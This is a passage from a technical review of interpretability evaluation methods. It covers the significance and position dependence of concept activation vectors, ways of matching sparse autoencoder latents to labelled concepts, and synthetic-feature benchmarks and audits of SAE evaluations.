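### Vectors tied to one part of the image

The null hypothesis for position is that CAVs cannot depend on where a concept appears. A convolutional layer's activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the image, with a list of numbers (one per channel) at each position. A classifier that receives the whole grid can weight the same channel differently at different positions. Nicolson and colleagues define a vector as position-dependent if images with the concept in one place always have a larger projection onto it than images with the concept in another.

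To check for this, they arranged the vector as a grid again and computed its length at each position. When the concept could appear anywhere in the images, the lengths were even on average. When it appeared only on the left, the vector was concentrated there, and they rejected the hypothesis. The average can be misleading because individual vectors may favour different positions, and these differences can cancel out when averaged.

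Position-dependent vectors can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the vector for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. The network had correctly learned that position matters. In the melanoma images, by contrast, the "dark borders" vector was concentrated at the top. Randomly flipping the example images made the classifier more accurate, but the vector stayed lopsided, so the example images can't have been the only cause.

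Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. To reduce this, they give each channel the same weight at every position, which is equivalent to summing the channel over the grid before training. On a 7 × 7 grid, this cuts the number of weights to learn by a factor of 49. The summed vectors relied much less on the corners, and their TCAV scores for unrelated classes were closer to 0.5. The method doesn't suit concepts partly defined by position, such as dark corners.

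### What a significant score shows

Instead of testing the mean TCAV score against 0.5, as Kim and colleagues did, Nicolson and colleagues compare it with the scores of random vectors, using Welch's t-test with a threshold of 0.01:

t = (m_c − m_r) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_r²/n_r),

where m, s and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of scores for the concept (c) and for random vectors (r). The random vectors usually average close to 0.5, so the baseline itself changes little. Their spread is more informative, because it shows how extreme a meaningless vector's score can be at that layer.

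Because all runs share the same concept images, both tests can show only that this set of images gives a repeatable result. Suppose the "concept" is 50 random photographs. By chance, they differ a little from the average photograph, perhaps by including more outdoor scenes, and this difference affects every vector.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose all class images have nearly parallel gradients and the concept set and random sets are the same size. In each run, the sensitivity is d + e, where d comes from the fixed concept set and e from that run's random photographs. For a meaningless concept set, d and e are both roughly Gaussian, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ. The share of runs with a positive sensitivity is then Φ(d/σ). Since d/σ is a standard Gaussian variable, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, about nine in ten meaningless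 sets would be significant at the 5% level. Comparing them with random vectors barely helps, because the shares for random vectors also average 0.5. Gradients vary more in a real network, so the rate will differ.

A fairer test repeats the whole procedure with made-up concepts. The researcher can pick 99 sets of random photographs, each the same size as the real concept set, and compute each set's mean score over the same number of runs. If the real concept's mean is further from 0.5 than all 99 of theirs, the p-value is 1/100.

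A TCAV analysis also needs a comparison network. Rahman and colleagues trained one on skin images with shuffled melanoma labels, so that it couldn't learn what melanoma looks like. Its largest TCAV effect was still 0.83 times the median for real melanoma classifiers, far above the limit of 0.25 they had set in advance. They ran TCAV on only one such network, but an effect this large is a reason to include one in any important analysis.

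Researchers also tend to run many tests. Testing 16 concepts on 6 classes and 4 layers takes 384 tests, and a threshold of 0.01 would produce about four false positives if no concept had an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 384. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Rahman and colleagues use, is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values, compares the k-th smallest of M with 0.05 × k/M, and counts every result up to the last one that passes as significant. For the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6, it finds three significant results, while Bonferroni finds one. Neither correction fixes a test whose runs all share the same concept images.

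### Whether the vector fits its label

Even a perfect significance test cannot establish which concept a vector represents. If all photographs of cars also show roads, a vector labeled "car" can represent roads and still have a stable and highly significant score.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurate such a substitute can be. For each of 148 concepts, they trained a normal classifier on ResNet-50's activations, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without. They then collected images without the concept that this classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to separate them from the original 50 images without the concept. None of the second classifier's training images contained the concept, but it detected the concept in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the normal one. An accuracy in this range is therefore weak evidence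 that a vector represents the concept rather than its usual surroundings.

They also stress that the two vectors had an average similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". This is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because the two classifiers shared their counterexamples, and that alone makes vectors similar.

A direct check is to test the classifier on difficult images, such as roads without cars and cars indoors. If it fails, similar images can be added to the training set. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also subtract the unwanted part from the vector. If v is the normal vector and w the substitute, both of length 1, the corrected vector is v − (v · w)w. For "car", this made roads and plants much less prominent in images generated to activate the vector. The subtraction can also remove part of the concept itself, for the same reason that forced orthogonality can.

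The most demanding check is to test TCAV on networks trained to detect a known target. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 networks to detect a single skin feature, with four networks for each of four features. They paired training images that differed in the target feature but were closely matched on six others, so that learning anything else would help little. TCAV passed if the target had the highest mean score, and differed significantly from random vectors, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16 networks and failed for all four vision transformers. Some settings used the last layers, where the score can only be 0 or 1, so a better choice of layers might have improved the results.

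TCAV's agreement with a network's intended target can be circular, as happened in an earlier version of the test. One network was meant to detect a bluish-white veil, but the training images with high veil labels differed from the others more in blood vessels than in the veil. TCAV still identified the veil as the target because its concept images came from the same flawed labels.

### A minimum report for a CAV result

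1. The images: how many there were in each set, where they came from, and what the concept images have in common besides the concept. Say which concepts shared counterexamples.
2. The vector: the method, the layers, and whether it has separate weights for each position. Give the classifier's accuracy on new images and, separately, on difficult ones. For convolutional layers, include a map of the vector's length at each position.
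3. The score: the mean and spread over runs, with new concept images in at least some of them. Add the average sensitivity and the share of class images whose sign changes between runs, since the TCAV score contains neither.
4. The layers: the result for every layer tested, including those that disagree, and a class for which the concept must matter.
5. Related concepts: the similarities between their vectors, next to how often the concepts occur together in the images. If a correction made the vectors orthogonal, also give the scores without it.
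6. The comparison: scores for made-up concepts that went through the same procedure and, where the result matters, for a network trained on shuffled labels. State the total number of tests, including the unsuccessful ones, and the correction used.
7. The claim: "Moving the activations in the direction that separates these images from those raises the output for zebras" is what a stable score supports. "The network uses stripes to recognise zebras" also requires evidence that the direction means stripes and that changing the stripes themselves changes the output.

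## Matching discovered concepts to human labels

A bottleneck model has one output for each labelled concept, and anyone who builds a CAV chooses the concept in advance. An SAE instead produces thousands of unnamed latents, and the evaluator has to find out which correspond to which labels. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs with 10,420 latents per layer on ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. It compared these latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins, which gives about 4.5 million possible pairs per layer.

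Evaluators often start by treating each latent as a yes-or-no detector, which fires on an example if its activation exceeds a threshold (often zero). Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fall on examples with the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's examples on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × hits / (firings + examples with the concept),

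where a hit is a firing on an example that has the concept.

### From single latents to groups

The simplest rule matches each concept to the latent with the highest F1 score, or the highest correlation if activation strength matters. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to networks trained on chess and Othello games, where a program can label every position with facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Their "coverage" metric is the average of the best F1 scores. Under this rule, one latent can match many concepts. A latent for "yellow" might be the best match for a yellow head, a yellow crown and a yellow throat.

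One-to-one assignment, computed with Hungarian matching as in the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), prevents several concepts from matching the same latent. If three yellow concepts share the same best latent, two of them get a worse one, and the average score falls. This lower average is right if the claim is that every concept has its own latent.

Both rules break down when an SAE spreads one concept over several latents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs show stripes, and an SAE has separate latents for striped breasts, wings and heads, no two of which fire on the same photograph:

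| Latent | Firings | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 for "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (striped breast) | 34 | 33 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| B (striped wings) | 34 | 32 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| C (striped head) | 32 | 30 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| D (brown plumage) | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A or B or C | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Simon and Zou count a latent as matched only if its F1 is above 0.5, and none of these four would pass. One-to-one matching pairs "striped" with latent A at 0.49 and leaves B and C without a label. If the evaluator joins the three latents with "or", so that the group fires whenever any of them does, the concept passes easily.

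Combining latents never lowers recall, but the group keeps every member's false alarms. If adding latent D recovered three of the five missing photographs, its 240 false alarms would still cut the F1 to about 0.44. Karvonen and colleagues therefore admit only latents with a precision of at least 0.95, which they choose on 1,000 games and use to reconstruct the boards of 1,000 others. On chess, the best scores were 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction, so groups probably recovered much that single latents missed. The comparison is rough because coverage weights rare and common properties equally and reconstruction does not. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both, so even the groups missed information present in the network.

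### Good matches by chance

The more latents a dictionary has, the better its best match will look, even if the latents are meaningless. Suppose 5 of 1,000 images show a rare concept and each latent fires on 5 images at random. A latent that fires on at least two of the concept's images has an F1 of at least 2 × 2/(5 + 5) = 0.4, and the probability of this is about 0.0002 for any given latent. The chance that at least one latent scores this high is about 2% in a dictionary of 100 latents and about 86% in a dictionary of 10,000. Searching for groups of latents makes chance matches more likely still, because there are far more combinations than latents.

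To rule out chance matches, pairs should be picked on one set of examples and scored on another, where the F1 of a latent that matched by luck will drop to nearly zero. Words from one document, or amino acids from one protein, should stay in the same set, because otherwise the second set isn't new. Simon and Zou required an F1 above 0.5 on both sets. Up to 2,548 latents per layer passed, covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 of ESM-2's own neurons, covering 15. A layer has only 320 neurons, so it is fairer to compare percentages, which were 24% of latents and 14% of neurons. When they shuffled ESM-2's weights before training the SAE, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds still matched single types of amino acid.

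A latent can score well only because the concept is common. If 60% of images have the concept, a latent that fires on every image has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. Held-out data won't reveal the problem, because the latent scores just as well on new images. To detect it, the evaluator reassigns the concept's labels to examples at random, repeats the whole search (including the choice of thresholds and groups) and records the score as a baseline. The latent that always fires gets 0.75 again, so a real match has to score clearly higher. CUB's voted labels should be shuffled between species, so that latents which merely recognise a species also raise the baseline.

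### Splitting and absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied two ways an SAE can divide a concept. In feature splitting, several more specific latents replace the single latent that a smaller SAE would have. For example, an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B had one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". In feature absorption, a latent seems to represent a general concept but does not activate on some of its examples, where more specific latents activate instead.

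Feature splitting and feature absorption both produce latents with high precision and incomplete recall, but they differ in which examples the latents miss. Suppose 200 words in a test set start with S, and no latent has any false alarms. With splitting, one latent covers the 120 lowercase words and another covers the 80 capitalised ones. With absorption, a general latent covers 150 words, and each of the other 50 has its own latent.

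| | Recall of the best latent | Its F1 | F1 with a second latent | Latents needed for full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Absorption | 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.860 | 51 |

The absorbed concept matches a single latent better than the split concept does, but combining a few latents doesn't improve the match enough to recover the concept. Chanin and colleagues therefore detect splitting by testing whether an extra latent helps. They train a probe on the best k latents, then on the best k + 1, and count a split if F1 rises by more than 0.03. In the clear cases they inspected, F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

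Their main example of absorption is a Gemma latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers took the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing it no longer had a significant effect.

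Absorption happens because training penalises activity. If the network represents "short" as the sum of two directions of length 1, "starts with S" and "short", then an SAE with one latent for each has a total activation of 2 on this word. A single latent that points along the sum can rebuild the same activation alone. Even if its direction must have length 1, as in many SAEs, it needs an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a formula for intermediate cases without that restriction. Let δ be the share of the general direction that the specific latent has absorbed, p the probability that only the general concept is present, and q the probability that both are. The expected penalty is

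p + (2 − δ)q,

and the rebuilding is perfect for every δ, so the penalty alone favours full absorption.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues took words whose first letter a probe on the network's activations classified correctly but every latent for that letter missed. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35, but object that the measure depends on three hand-set thresholds, has no estimate of false positives and covers only first letters. Chanin and colleagues think the measure underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which several latents absorb a concept together.

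Sparsity also changes the kind of error, which F1 alone does not show. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

Low recall can also come from labels that cover too much. One ESM-2 latent fires on two fixed positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011 because the label covers hundreds of amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore compute recall per domain, which raises it to 1. The adjusted score is evidence that the latent detects the domain, but not that it marks where the domain begins and ends.

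### Group matching tested on edited images

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, combine group matching with a test on images that differ in one labelled property. They build each group step by step:

1. Start with an empty group and a list of all images that have the attribute.
2. Find the latent that best matches the list. The recommended measure is F0.5, which is 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall) and favours precision.
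3. Join this latent to the group by "or". If the group's F1 against the full labels does not rise, drop the latent and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the images on which the latent fires from the list and return to step 2, up to a maximum group size (three by default).

For the striped birds, the procedure picks A, B and C in that order, and the F1 rises from 0.49 to 0.77 to 0.95. Removing the images that the group already covers is essential. When the researchers instead joined the ten latents with the best individual scores, one SAE with 256 latents scored 0.08 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with object labels. The step-by-step procedure scored 0.34. (The paper's printed formula for the score joins latents by "and", but its algorithm uses "or".)

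The matching score is the average F1 over attributes. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score an untrained SAE gets from the same search, because the untrained SAE's score rises steadily with dictionary size. This correction is stricter than correcting for chance, since an untrained SAE still receives informative activations.

A latent can match a label on photographs because it responds to an object's surroundings. For the label "sports ball", the four images that most activated one matched latent all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. To catch such cases, the researchers used an image generator to edit single properties. Their synCUB dataset has 2,933 pairs of bird images in which one attribute changes, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. Their synCOCO dataset has 2,534 pairs in which the second image lacks one type of object. People checked every synCOCO pair the researchers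 kept, but only the synCUB pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind check, reviewers rejected about 11% of a sample of unflagged synCUB pairs.

For each pair, the group for the added attribute gets +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The group for the removed attribute gets a value in the same way. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score (TAPAScore) is

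TAPAScore = average for added attributes − average for removed attributes.

If the "spotted" group switches on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, its average is 0.55. If the "solid" group switches on in 10% and off in 40%, its average is −0.30, and the score is 0.85. The maximum score is 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, which has no additions, so scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

The researchers trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image networks: CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They compared four types of SAE. TopK keeps the 32 most active latents for each image, and BatchTopK keeps an average of 32 per image across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. With CLIP and group matching, the scores changed with dictionary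 size as follows:

| SAE type | Matching, CUB | TAPAScore, synCUB | Matching, COCO | TAPAScore, synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 latents | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Similar to matching | Rises, then levels off | Falls at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Similar to matching | Rises, then levels off | Best at 2,048, but low overall |
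| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises | Roughly stable | Rises, then levels off | Falls only at 4,096 |

Larger dictionaries can match the labels better but respond less reliably when the labelled property changes. Across all the SAEs, matching scores and TAPAScores rose together on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

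The evidence for that advice is mixed. With DINOv2 the decline was milder, and on synCUB the Matryoshka SAEs did best at the largest sizes. The training sets were also small. On CUB, larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new activations less accurately, which suggests overfitting. On COCO, however, reconstruction kept improving while the TAPAScore fell, so overfitting can't explain those results. In the board-game networks, Karvonen and colleagues found that 8,192 latents gave better coverage and reconstruction than 4,096, but they did not test the latents on targeted changes.

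TAPAScore passes a basic check, since it was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. It measures only the groups for the edited attributes, so Klotz and colleagues also counted how often the other groups changed. Groups for untouched attributes switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. A rate of 21% is high for attributes that were supposed to stay fixed, though the researchers call both rates low. Imperfect edits and latents shared by several groups may explain some of these changes.

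### Comparing a dictionary with a bottleneck model

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* compares directions as well as firings. Its reference is a trained bottleneck model, in which every labelled concept i has a direction vᵢ. The SAE's latents have directions dⱼ, which form the rows of a matrix D. For each concept, the method looks for a mixture of latents with no negative weights:

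αᵢ = the α ≥ 0 that minimises ‖vᵢ − αᵀD‖² + λ‖α‖₁.

Two of the measures are computed from this mixture. Coverage is Σ‖αᵢᵀD‖² / Σ‖vᵢ‖², and is the measure on which a random SAE scored higher than a trained one. It is unrelated to the coverage measure of Karvonen and colleagues. Sparsity is the number of latents with a non-zero weight in αᵢ, and it matters because a concept that needs 3 latents is easier to understand than one that needs 300.

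Two more measures compare latents and concepts in pairs. Geometric alignment finds, for each latent, the largest absolute correlation between its direction and any concept's direction, then averages over latents. Activation alignment does the same with their activations on a dataset. The paper also reports the R² of a linear prediction of the concept activations from all the latents together. Finally, it maps each latent to its most correlated concept and reports an F1 score for how well the most active latents on each image agree with the most active concepts.

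No single measure is enough to match latents to known concepts. If two latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), together they fully cover a concept along (1, 1), but each is 45 degrees away from it. A latent can also point in the right direction but fail to activate. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Bal (2026) in which 22 latents of a well-trained SAE closely matched the direction of a true feature, but 2 of them never activated when that feature was present.

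The alignment measures average over latents, which conflicts with the paper's view that a good SAE may have many latents without a label. If 40 of 4,096 latents match a concept perfectly and the others each have a best correlation of 0.05, alignment is only 0.06. The experiments soften the matching by averaging each latent's 20 highest correlations, but this penalises a latent that matches exactly one concept. The paper reports that larger dictionaries improved coverage while alignment fell modestly, and it recommends about twice as many latents as activations. Alignment would also fall if the additional latents represented things nobody had labelled, so these results are weaker support for Klotz and colleagues than they appear.

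### What an unmatched latent means

Most latents in a large dictionary match nothing. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the ESM-2 latents across layers. An unmatched latent may be noise, a real concept that nobody labelled, or a piece of a labelled concept. Three tests help to separate these:

| Explanation | Does it return after retraining with a new seed? | Does a description predict its activations on new examples? | Does it improve a labelled concept's group on held-out data? |
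|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rarely | No | No |
| Unlabelled concept | Usually | Yes | No |
| Piece of a labelled concept | Often | Yes, if the piece is a natural one | Yes |

Retraining with different seeds helps show whether a latent is noise, but it is not decisive. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that latents which recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and make the network's predictions. The unstable latents had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface details, but together they occupied a similar part of the activation space in every run. They may therefore divide real information arbitrarily, so a latent that does not recur is not necessarily noise.

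A description is convincing only if it works on examples that were not used to write it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences that most activated a coordinate of the language model BERT. People found a pattern in 80% of these sets, but also in 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions from proteins with different levels of activation, then predict how strongly each latent would respond to other proteins. They also found a cluster of latents without a Swiss-Prot label that all responded to glycosyltransferases, a family of enzymes, which is good evidence of a real concept that the label set lacks.

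The pieces of a split concept usually have high precision and low recall for some label, like the tyrosine recombinase latent. They can also lie close together, like three neighbouring ESM-2 latents that responded to different parts of the binding site in kinases, another family of enzymes. But a split may not reflect real subtypes. In a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) that Shi and colleagues report, the data had only two true features, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 latents did better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary of two. If the pieces don't differ in any way we can describe, the training objective may have created them.

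A latent can also fail to match a label because it combines several concepts. Chanin and colleagues cite a latent for "Einstein" that a second SAE, trained on the first one's directions, split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Such a latent would have low recall for each of these labels, as would a latent that covers only part of one concept, but the inputs it fires on would fit several labels at once.

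Finally, the labels may be incomplete. Three of the four images that most activated a group for "orange upperparts" in CUB lacked the label because the orange was on the underside, so the group had detected the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", one of the top images was mislabelled. An evaluator should therefore look at a latent's strongest false positives before calling it a poor match. Simon and Zou used such disagreements to suggest annotations missing from protein databases.

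## Testing extraction methods on data with known features

Matching latents to human labels can't show how many of a network's features an SAE has missed, because nobody has a complete list of those features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives this as one reason the evidence for SAE-based interpretations is weak. Researchers can avoid this problem by training an SAE on artificial activations. They choose a set of feature directions, add up random combinations of them to make the activations, and count how many of the chosen directions the SAE finds.

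### Superposition

The artificial data should include superposition, the difficulty that SAEs are meant to overcome. A layer with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to each other, but a network may use superposition to represent many more features than that. The features' directions then overlap, so a reading along one also picks up part of the others.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three features in a layer of two numbers. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine similarity of −½. To read a feature, the decoder projects the activations onto its direction and replaces negative results with zero:

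| Active features (strength 1) | Readings along the three directions | After replacing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder's readings are exact when one feature is active. When two are active, it identifies the right features but reads each at half its strength. When three are active, the activations are the same as when none is. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

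A low score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent. Suppose a single number stores two independent yes-or-no features as h = f₁ − f₂. If both are rare, the sign of h nearly always shows which one is active. But a linear probe can explain only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

### Good reconstruction without the features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and made each activation by combining about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave every SAE ideal settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active per example. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

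In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 6% of examples to about 3 in a million, because real features are thought to vary widely in frequency.

| SAE type | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7% to 9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7% to 9% |
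| Matryoshka | 0.03% (1 feature) | 7% to 9% |

The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance when frequencies were equal, and all four types explained about 71% when they varied. Someone who saw only these figures would have no reason to suspect the directions were wrong.

A rough calculation shows how this is possible. In 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.1. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest one to a given activation typically has a similarity of about 0.35, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the squared length. Twenty such steps would remove over 90%, even though the directions are unrelated to the true features. An ordinary SAE can't search this thoroughly, because its encoder chooses all the latents in one step, but a large dictionary clearly makes good reconstruction possible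 even with wrong directions.

Recovery with varied frequencies is low partly because the measure counts rare and common features equally. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. In the experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. TopK therefore missed mainly features that hardly ever occur, while the other types missed a large part of the activity. Whether the rare features matter depends on the purpose, and they may be the only relevant ones for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

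Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 active latents per example, while the other types let the number vary. They did not test this explanation, and the true number of active features also varied, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

### Random baselines on real networks

For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three baselines whose training was restricted. The first froze the latents' directions at random values. The second let those directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or higher. The third froze the encoder's directions, which largely fixed the inputs that activated each latent.

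The researchers trained these on two language models. The next table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing accuracy is for the single best latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score comes from RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country a city is in, without altering other facts about the same thing.

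| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote a description of each latent, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. These predictions were about as accurate for the SAE with nearly fixed directions (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90).

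Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline did well on all the tests. Across all the layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

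The directions in the most successful baseline are also not entirely random, because training can change them substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that value. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, random directions typically have similarities of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The baseline with fully frozen directions is a cleaner control, and its editing score was much lower than that of the trained SAE.

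Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar description and reconstruction scores whether the language model has trained or random weights. By contrast, matching features to Swiss-Prot labels clearly distinguished the real protein model from the shuffled one.

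### Features with families and correlations

Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features are independent of each other, but real concepts are not. Every golden retriever is a dog, for example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. Each parent has four children, and each tree has three generations below its root. The program makes an activation as follows:

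1. Choose the active features at random. Some features are far more common than others, and weak correlations link them.
2. Switch off every feature whose parent is inactive. If several children of the same parent are active, keep only one, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
3. Draw a strength for each remaining feature. A child's strength increases with its parent's.
4. Multiply each direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant.

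About 34 features are active on average. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models are always smaller than the number of true features.

Two scores compare an SAE with the known features. The first, also called MCC, pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarities of their directions. Unlike the MCC for codes and factors, it doesn't use correlations across examples. The second score treats each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it in direction and averages the F1 scores.

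No SAE came close to a perfect result. Matryoshka SAEs learned the directions that best matched the true features and had the best F1, about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a simple readout could recover the information. Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well.

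Researchers had already seen all these patterns in SAEs for language models, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that results on their data carry over to language models. The match is some evidence, but other kinds of artificial data might produce the same patterns.

In the same benchmark, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the types tested, but poor scores for directions and F1. These SAEs choose latents one at a time. At each step, they pick the latent whose direction best fits what is left of the activation, then subtract its contribution.

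Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which increases the overlap between features. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its directions and F1 got worse. The earlier calculation shows a similar pattern for random directions. With 4,096 of them and 25 steps, the procedure would explain about a fifth of the variance in 1,536 dimensions, a third in 768 and nearly three quarters in 256. A thorough search can thus improve reconstruction without finding the features, especially when they overlap heavily.

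Rankings on the benchmark depend on how the SAEs were trained. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on it and found that, of four types, Matryoshka had the worst directions and TopK the best. Their training settings differed from those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who had changed the training of their Matryoshka SAEs to reduce the number of latents that almost never activate. Korznikov and colleagues also used a score without one-to-one pairing.

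The effects of poor training can be mistaken for a scientific finding. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes small networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When features were active in only 1% of cases, 82% of them still appeared to be in superposition because the networks had not trained for long enough. It therefore helps to include a case where the right answer is obvious.

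### Auditing a benchmark

Known features can also be used to test the tests. SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them in three ways: by repeating each test on the same SAE, by following scores during training, and by comparing scores with known quality. Besides RAVEL and the test of written descriptions, they were:

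- Sparse probing, which trains a probe on the few latents that best predict a concept. SAEBench's original version uses 5 datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each probe by cross-validation.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which starts with a biased probe. For example, if all the doctors in the training data are men and all the others are women, a probe for "doctor" can rely on gender. The evaluator removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias returns on balanced data.
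- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which trains probes for several related classes, such as four professions. The evaluator removes the N latents that matter most to one probe. The score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the others.

**Repeating the test.** Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with different random seeds. For sparse probing with a single latent, the mean accuracy was 0.722 and the standard deviation s was 0.009. When two SAEs are each tested once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Since s is itself an estimate from five runs, the 95% threshold uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

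minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × 0.009 ≈ 0.035.

If one SAE scores 0.72 and another 0.75, the gap could be noise from the test. The noise threshold for sae-probes was only 0.004, so the same gap would be convincing there. But these thresholds don't include the effects of retraining the SAE, which can be larger.

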